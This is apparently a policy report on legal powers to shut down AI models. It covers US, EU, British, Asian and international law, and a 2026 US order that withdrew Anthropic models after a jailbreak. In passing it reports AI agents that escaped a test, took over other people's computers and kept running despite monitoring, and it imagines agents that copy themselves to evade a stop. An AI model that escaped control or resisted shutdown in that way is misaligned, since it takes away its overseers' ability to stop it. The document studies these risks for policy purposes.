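The economic powers act requires a threat to have a foreign source. It might well apply if a foreign government had stolen a model and was using it against American hospitals. If an American company's own agents had escaped from a test in California, the foreign source would be missing, although the danger could be greater.

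Courts are the most flexible of these options, since a judge can tailor an order to the facts. But California's attorney general did not sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents until November, four months after the July attack. A judge can act within hours only if lawyers already have the evidence and a legal claim that fits.

The government can also ask a company to delay or halt a model. In June OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 release at the administration's request, under protest. OpenAI complied because it wanted to stay on good terms with the administration, but officials cannot enforce a voluntary arrangement if a company refuses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not cover halting a model.

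### The EU's button and its recall power

The EU AI Act covers shutdowns in two places, which Perez finds poorly connected. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The people whom the user organisation assigns to oversee the system may use it, but no public authority may. The requirement isn't binding yet because a law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review.

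Authorities instead use their powers over products on the market. If a high-risk system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the national regulator can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the regulator must act itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the use of a system, so this power covers systems that are already running. Three weeks is reasonable for a faulty hiring tool but far too long for an agent that copies itself every ten minutes, though the regulator may set a shorter deadline.

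Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider of the large models underlying such systems to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, roughly what a month of defiance could cost under the American bill.

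Article 93 has no emergency procedure. The Commission's AI Office may first request documents, evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives, and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act doesn't require all of these steps before a recall, so the Commission could move quickly in principle. Before imposing a fine, however, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow a response. These steps would give a company many opportunities to delay.

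In case A, a cooperative developer would probably act on the first phone call from Brussels, so the slow procedure wouldn't matter much. A recall fits case B badly because it takes a model off the market, and OpenAI's test agents were never on the market.

The Act could also make something like case C worse. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it legally becomes the provider. The firm that trained the model may still run it, but then owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. As Perez points out, the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system.

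Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable. Article 26 gives user organisations a similar discretion, since they must suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. These rules might work well with a careful company, but one that doesn't look for problems will have fewer reasons to stop.

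### Britain

Britain has no AI-specific shutdown power. Supporters of such a power proposed a last-resort version covering data centres, which would have suited case C better than an order to the developer. The government has rejected a kill-switch amendment, and its AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

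The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a broad power to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting supplies of money, water or energy. The regulations can prohibit activities and authorise the seizure or destruction of property, so they could probably cover a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

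That gives Britain clearer time limits than most AI-specific laws do. But ministers must first show that existing law is too slow or inadequate, and no government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would have to draft regulations for an unfamiliar technology during the emergency. They could at least prepare a draft and a list of data-centre operators to call now.

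### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the widest power on paper. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Anyone who receives such an order must comply unless they have good cause not to.

One advantage of giving many officials this power is that nobody needs to find the one person with authority. But the act doesn't specify which agency should respond or whom it should approach first. It also doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown function, and the science minister may only recommend it. Perez finds it hard to see how the power could deal with an actual emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January, doesn't help much. The minister can order a company to stop violating certain safety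 duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Perez considers the division of responsibilities in Vietnam's AI law, in force since March, the most complete of any national law he surveyed. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether the company acts. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a finding that they risk serious harm is enough for the authorities to act.

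China's rules come from a concern with controlling information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content. Regulators may order a service suspended if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Several departments enforce the measures under five statutes.

New Chinese measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the records. According to Perez, no other existing law even partly specifies what to preserve after a stop. But the measures apply to services such as AI companions, so they wouldn't cover agents in a developer's internal test.

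### Seven out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two laws each from Korea and China, and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system in operation. Under the EU Act, private parties control the stop mechanism, so Korea and Vietnam are the only countries in the survey whose officials can directly order a running system to stop.

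Some of the seven entries are modest. California's is the survey's only binding American stopping requirement, and it applies when a licensee alters an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must then revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system, though it keeps running for everyone else.

The ratio of seven to forty slightly understates how common binding requirements are. Thirteen of the forty entries are state statutes on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. If they counted as one, the survey would have 28 entries, and a quarter would contain a binding requirement. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as a Texas statute that lets the state suspend a self-driving vehicle's authorisation.

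The other instruments include company policies, in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each say they will delay or halt development, or withhold a release, in certain circumstances. None of these policies commits the company to stopping a model that is already running. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work this year, so the companies may be willing to do more than their policies promise, but a regulator couldn't hold them to it.

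The larger gap is that no instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which are the only places left to act in case C. Perez proposes an emergency authority to order interruption at this level, and a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every site where one can be halted. Without that duty, an official might have the right to order a data centre to isolate one customer, but the staff might not know how to do it.

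### Arguments over mandated switches

Critics' first worry is that a government will use the switch against a company it dislikes. The American bill gives some grounds for this, since the Secretary is a political appointee who decides alone whether an incident has occurred and also hears the first appeal. The sponsors can answer that the risk already exists. Lieu's office complains that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and a law adapted to the purpose has fewer safeguards than one written for it. Their bill would at least let the company go to court and require a report to Congress.

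This reply is partly persuasive, but it doesn't justify a week's wait for the Secretary's answer. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Requiring the Secretary to send a judge the evidence within a day or two would come closer to that standard without delaying the stop.

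Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. The House bill's vague definition of loss of control supports their criticism. Kennedy has conceded that his own bill is imperfect but calls it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

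Paul objected to the cost and breadth of Kennedy's mandate. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the House bill they wouldn't, because a medical practice doesn't earn $500 million from selling an AI system. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would cost the smallest covered company 1 per cent of its AI revenue. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers with good controls will release products faster: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." His point is fair as it applies to customers' trust, but he gives no evidence that a federal mandate would speed up releases, and developers who see a commercial benefit in controls can already add them.

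Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and he would rather require monitoring. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents did take over other people's computers, but Hugging Face managed to shut them out. Monitoring alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June and the run still continued. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what Gates wants, with national standards for tracking agents, identifying who runs them and revoking their access.

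A mandate could also create false assurance. The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, but it doesn't require drills. A software update could break a company's switch without anyone noticing, and the company could appear to comply for years until officials discovered the failure during an emergency. California's plan for independent checks addresses this problem best so far, provided that the checkers stop real services and don't only review documentation.

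A shutdown would do the most harm to hospitals, banks and others that rely on the service. The House bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. For an actual order, it requires the action to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident" but doesn't mention the damage the shutdown would do. SB 1047 required developers to consider that damage before enacting a shutdown. One more sentence in the House bill would give the Secretary the same duty, which would matter most when the evidence of danger is weak and many hospitals use the model.

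## How one country's order became a worldwide shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Within hours, the company had withdrawn them from all customers worldwide.

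### From release to withdrawal

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

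The times below are US Eastern. They come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tue 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thu 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the bypass |
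| Fri 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable |
| Fri 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| Fri 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| Fri 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| Fri 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
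| Tue 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| Wed 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic's source told Axios that the 1 p.m. caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Reuters, describes about 24 hours of efforts involving several senior officials. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the administration first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily. Both versions could be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of a longer argument. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., and Anthropic did not receive a legal order until almost three hours later.

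### How fast it was

Users lost access about 4 hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived, nine hours after the ultimatum and more than a day after Jassy's warning. Even the shortest of these intervals is more than four times the 61 minutes in case A's latency budget. But that interval is probably longer than the technical work took, because Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after they learned the controls were coming. Anthropic's statements don't give the time each region or cloud service stopped.

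The episode is weak evidence about harder emergencies. As in case A, the developer complied, this time after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Neither model resisted, and nobody had to find escaped copies. Closing user access was enough because the government objected to who could use the models, not to anything the models were doing on their own.

### Two accounts of the bypass

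David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations.

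On 12 June Anthropic said the bypass was essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and the company said other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. It also said that researchers from the Commerce Department's AI centre had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

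Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Her reading supports Anthropic's, though she wasn't entirely independent, since Anthropic had given her the report.

If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, who could use another model for the same work. An official might reply that even a small gap in the safeguards is a warning when the model behind them has Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic answers that it sets Fable's filters to block many harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, so that a minor bypass gets through only this safety margin. The design is sensible, but officials who had to decide within a day had no agreed way to tell a bypass of this margin from a more serious one.

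Politics made agreement harder. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Officials were also unhappy about how widely Anthropic was sharing an earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

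### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Without one, the company could serve only US citizens and permanent residents who were inside the United States. It could not serve an American travelling in France or a Canadian engineer living in Ohio without permanent residency. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

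Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most users abroad but not foreign nationals in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Switching both models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply. Customers could still use Anthropic's other Claude models.

### What a narrower stop would have required

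To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status. Location is easier to determine, although a user can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. To verify immigration status, someone would have to check a document such as a passport or a permanent resident card.

Many users also reach a model through another company's product. Anthropic then sees that company's account, not the person using it, so each business customer would have to check its own staff and users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such internal controls.

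Even a good nationality check would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 50 million people in the United States use a model and 5 million of them are foreign nationals. A check that is right 99 per cent of the time would admit 50,000 people the order excludes, each a possible violation, and lock out 450,000 people entitled to use the service.

Everyone would lose privacy, since even Americans would have to prove their nationality. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. Checking passports would have let it link a month of someone's questions, perhaps about an illness or a divorce, to a verified name and nationality. A thief or a government demanding the records could then learn both what was asked and who asked it. An outside service could reduce this danger by checking the document and sending the developer only a yes or no, but the developer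 would have to set that up before an emergency. Users without the right papers would still lose access.

Approving organisations is much easier than checking individuals, because the developer needs only a list of customers and nobody has to show a passport. Commerce took this approach on 26 June, when it let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. But private individuals and small firms are unlikely to be on the list.

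Anthropic could also have restricted what Fable did instead of who used it. Since the bypass looked like ordinary software repair, a crude block would have stopped much legitimate programming. Anthropic eventually trained a more precise filter, but this took about two weeks, and the filter still flags more harmless coding requests than before. For a short emergency, though, sending all software-repair requests to an older model would have disrupted customers less than withdrawing Fable.

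### The legal case, premise by premise

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on what American companies may send abroad. For the whole order to be lawful on that basis, five things had to be true:

1. Commerce may impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter.
2. The provisions Lutnick cited cover the danger he had in mind.
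3. The models are "technology" under the export rules.
4. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export.
5. Letting someone use a model remotely releases its technology to that person.

The private letter is the best-established part. An "is informed" letter notifies a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and Commerce can send one without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that approval makes the letters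 faster to issue but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

The provisions Lutnick cited were a poor match for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which applies when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using that section to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

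Whether a model counts as technology depends on which part of it Commerce means. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify one. Model weights fit this definition most easily. The Biden administration had written a rule controlling them, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The Harvard essay also points to an exception for widely disseminated software, which Anthropic could plausibly have claimed.

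The deemed-export rule, which covers releases inside the country, is familiar law. If a French engineer at Anthropic examines the weights in San Francisco, that counts as the company exporting them to France.

The last premise matters most, because ordinary users never receive the weights, the design or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing controls did not already cover it. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

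Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the running version, so the mere possibility of extracting something valuable doesn't normally count as a release.

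Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, he called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". He suggested that Commerce could treat some of a model's answers as technology if a recipient needed them to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would avoid the argument over release, since the user obviously receives the answer. But he thought it far from clear that remote use was itself an export, and a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

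The published letter weakened his theory, because in it Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with court decisions protecting published computer code as speech. These doubts seem stronger than the case for the order. Commerce could probably have controlled who handled the weights, but that alone would not have disconnected ordinary users.

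### Would sanctions law have worked better?

The Treasury could have tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. It covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. The government could have argued that providing the service was the forbidden transaction, without having to prove a release. It might also have relied on Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting American communications technology.

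According to the Harvard essay, this route has an even weaker legal basis. Under a provision known as the Berman Amendment, the president may not use the act to restrict "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's answers. The executive order concerns imports and requires agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries, a label that would be hard to apply to Canada or Britain. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it might not have been able to act as quickly.

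### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion makes software for lawyers and is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The company asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority and that the models' answers were protected informational materials.

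Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. No judge ruled on any of the five premises, so Commerce could send a similar letter and the same arguments would begin again. An order that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge because it may end when a court has barely started on the case.

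In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a district judge found the label unconstitutional in August. A divided appeals court panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither decision settles whether using a model counts as an export.

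### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks on the first weekend, but these had ended without a deal by Tuesday, 16 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently provide such safeguards.

The first concession came on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which Lutnick exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it.

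Fable's return depended more on the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to Anthropic's services the next day and was due to follow on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

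Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging bypasses. The proposed scale would measure how much capability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Such a scale might have shortened the argument in June if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

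The deal left the government's power intact. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models before release. One person familiar with the June order told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Users and governments abroad

Foreign users lost the models without any action by their own governments. The order interrupted safety testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Next Web reports. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

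Europe's dependence on American providers was already contentious, and the order gave politicians a vivid example of the risk. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, concluded that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". At the G7 summit in France the following week, with Trump in the room, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

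Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off its allies. In a memorandum released a week before the order, the administration had also insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, yet allied governments that relied on Mythos had no such protection against Washington.

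## Ordering a stop on servers in another country

In June, American officials put pressure on a company in San Francisco, and its staff cut off users abroad, including in Tokyo and Paris. A government can stop an AI model on a foreign server in three ways. It can order a company to do it, ask the host state to act, or have its own officers break into the server remotely without asking permission. The last is the hardest to justify legally.

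### The *Lotus* case

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

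The court's 1927 judgment distinguishes two powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad, and the court left states "a wide measure of discretion" in using it. Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's authority to compel compliance through its own acts. The court said that, unless a custom or treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

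Turkey won because it had arrested Demons on its own soil, and because the collision had its effects on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. The court said it would have been unlawful for a warship to send an officer aboard a foreign vessel at sea to take evidence.

A state could make it an offence for a developer to leave a dangerous model running on servers abroad, at least if the model harms people in that state. It could then fine the developer's local office or arrest a director who enters the country. But it could not send police to the foreign data centre. On the traditional view, its police could not log in remotely to stop the model either.

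Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval, and later treaties reversed its result for ship collisions. Most lawyers now expect a state to show a real connection with the conduct it regulates, such as the nationality of the people involved or substantial effects at home. The judgment's ban on enforcement abroad has kept more support. Lubin (2022), in *The Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in the Datasphere*, treats the ban as the starting point for online policing, although he doubts that a case about a collision between two steamers can settle how police should act online.

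### Ordering a company to act abroad

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could have fetched them without leaving the United States, so the dispute was over whether the server's location or the staff's location mattered. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, and a court held it in contempt. An appeals court reversed that decision, ruling that the statute did not apply to data stored abroad, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

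Congress settled the matter before the Supreme Court ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The government obtained a new warrant, and on 17 April, more than four years after the first, the justices declared the original dispute moot (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

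The control test would suit a shutdown well. A developer that can end a model's processes in Dublin from California controls them as fully as Microsoft controlled the emails. But the CLOUD Act covers data, so no judge could use it to make a developer stop inference. The Act's duty to preserve data might still keep a developer from deleting some of the records it holds abroad. The four-year delay would matter much more with a running agent than it did with stored emails.

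The act also lets companies challenge an order that creates a conflict of laws, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling notes. This right applies only if the conflict is with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) lists two agreements in force, with Britain and Australia. A conflict with Irish law would not qualify, although a company could still ask an American court to take that law into account.

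The Canadian case *Google v. Equustek* is closer to a shutdown, because the court ordered a company to change what it did worldwide. Equustek, a technology firm, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's intellectual property as its own. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online. Google removed some of Datalink's pages, but only from Canadian search results, and Datalink moved the material to new pages. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results everywhere.

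In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the worldwide injunction against Google by seven votes to two. A court may forbid conduct anywhere in the world if an injunction needs that reach to be effective, according to Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction*. Google had done nothing unlawful, but it was the company able to limit the harm. A judge could say the same of a cloud company that hosts somebody else's dangerous agent.

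The comparison with *Equustek* is weaker on the harm an order would cause. *The Internet Has No Borders* (Winegust, 2017) quotes the court's finding that the harm to Google would be "minimal to non-existent". A worldwide shutdown could disrupt hospitals in twenty countries, so a judge following *Equustek* would need much stronger evidence of danger before ordering one.

Google then obtained a ruling from a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. The Canadian court still refused to lift it, because Google could obey both countries. Laws conflict only when one country forbids what another requires, and American law did not require Google to list Datalink's websites.

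The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for failing to remove certain links about people from its search results worldwide. The court held that EU law required Google only to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries and to discourage users in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court did not forbid worldwide orders, which a national authority may still make after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

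A stop like this would block a model's users in Europe and leave it running elsewhere. That would be proportionate for a chatbot that breaks European privacy rules. It would not stop an agent in Texas from attacking a hospital in Lyon, because the agent doesn't need a European customer account. To stop that agent, a European authority would have to order a worldwide stop, an option the court left open, and then find a way to enforce it.

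Enforcement depends on what the company has to lose in the country giving the order. A state with no direct control over a foreign company can sometimes use the company's dependence on that state's banks or technology. Chavez reports that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The bank was already in trouble at home, so the American threat may only have hastened its closure. A foreign data-centre operator that needs American chips and software updates might still comply within a day, without any American official acting abroad.

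### Asking the host state

Unlike a foreign government, the host state has police who may lawfully enter the building where the servers are. The formal way to ask for its help is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities obtain evidence for another's criminal case. A prosecutor sends the request to a central office at home, which checks it and passes it to its foreign counterpart. Officials there check it against their own law and may have to apply to a court. The evidence then returns by the same route.

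A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that requests normally took six to 24 months. Lubin repeats the common description of the process as "abysmally slow" and notes that conflicting rules about access to data often lead to full or partial refusals. Even if reforms cut the average from ten months to ten days, a request would take more than 200 times as long as the 61 minutes in case A's latency budget.

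The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, contains faster procedures for emergencies. Police can use a 24-hour network of contacts to obtain stored data from a provider in another country without first making a formal request for assistance. If they do need formal assistance, the host country must handle an emergency request very quickly. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An AI agent that disables hospital equipment would meet that test, but one that only empties bank accounts might not.

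The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to come into force. By the end of 2023 it had two, from Serbia and Japan. A government that plans to use it should check whether it is in force and whether the host country has joined. In 2024 Ireland, which hosts many of Europe's data centres, had signed the underlying convention but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates had done neither.

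Even a fast version of this system would be better suited to gathering evidence than to ordering a shutdown. It obliges the host to preserve, search for and hand over data, but not to switch off a machine. Delay is also more harmful in a shutdown case, because the agent continues to do harm while the paperwork is processed, whereas a file can be preserved in the meantime. The procedures assume a criminal investigation, but a model may malfunction when nobody has committed a crime. The host also has less reason to agree to a shutdown, which may disrupt its own hospitals and banks, than to copying a file, which is almost no burden.

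The contact network would be more useful for a simple warning. An official can phone a counterpart abroad, give them the address, the server cabinet number and the evidence, and ask that country to act under its own law. How fast it acts then depends on whether its officials have a suitable legal power, and in most countries they don't.

A foreign company can also act voluntarily. Lubin describes how the FBI and Microsoft have dealt with botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They obtain American court orders that compel companies in the United States to lock domain names or disable internet addresses. They then show the same orders to providers abroad and ask them to cooperate. If a data-centre operator finds the evidence convincing and switches off a customer's machine, it is exercising its own rights over its building, so no foreign state has enforced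 anything there.

The Budapest Convention lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. Russia opposes the convention partly because its own officials would have no say in such cases. This provision concerns access to data, so it would not by itself allow police to stop a model that they had reached with the owner's permission.

### How police stopped Emotet

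The operation against Emotet may be the closest thing so far to a cross-border kill switch. Emotet was malicious software that spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. They controlled those computers through several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

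German investigators started on the case in 2018. BornCity reports that they used mutual legal assistance to obtain data from servers in other European countries, and that the data led them to more of the network. They thus used this slow procedure for the investigation, which took years. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of the network together.

Police then replaced the Emotet file on servers in their own countries with one they had written. Infected computers downloaded it during a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports about 1.6 million apparently infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The FBI also notified authorities in over 50 countries that companies there were hosting compromised addresses.

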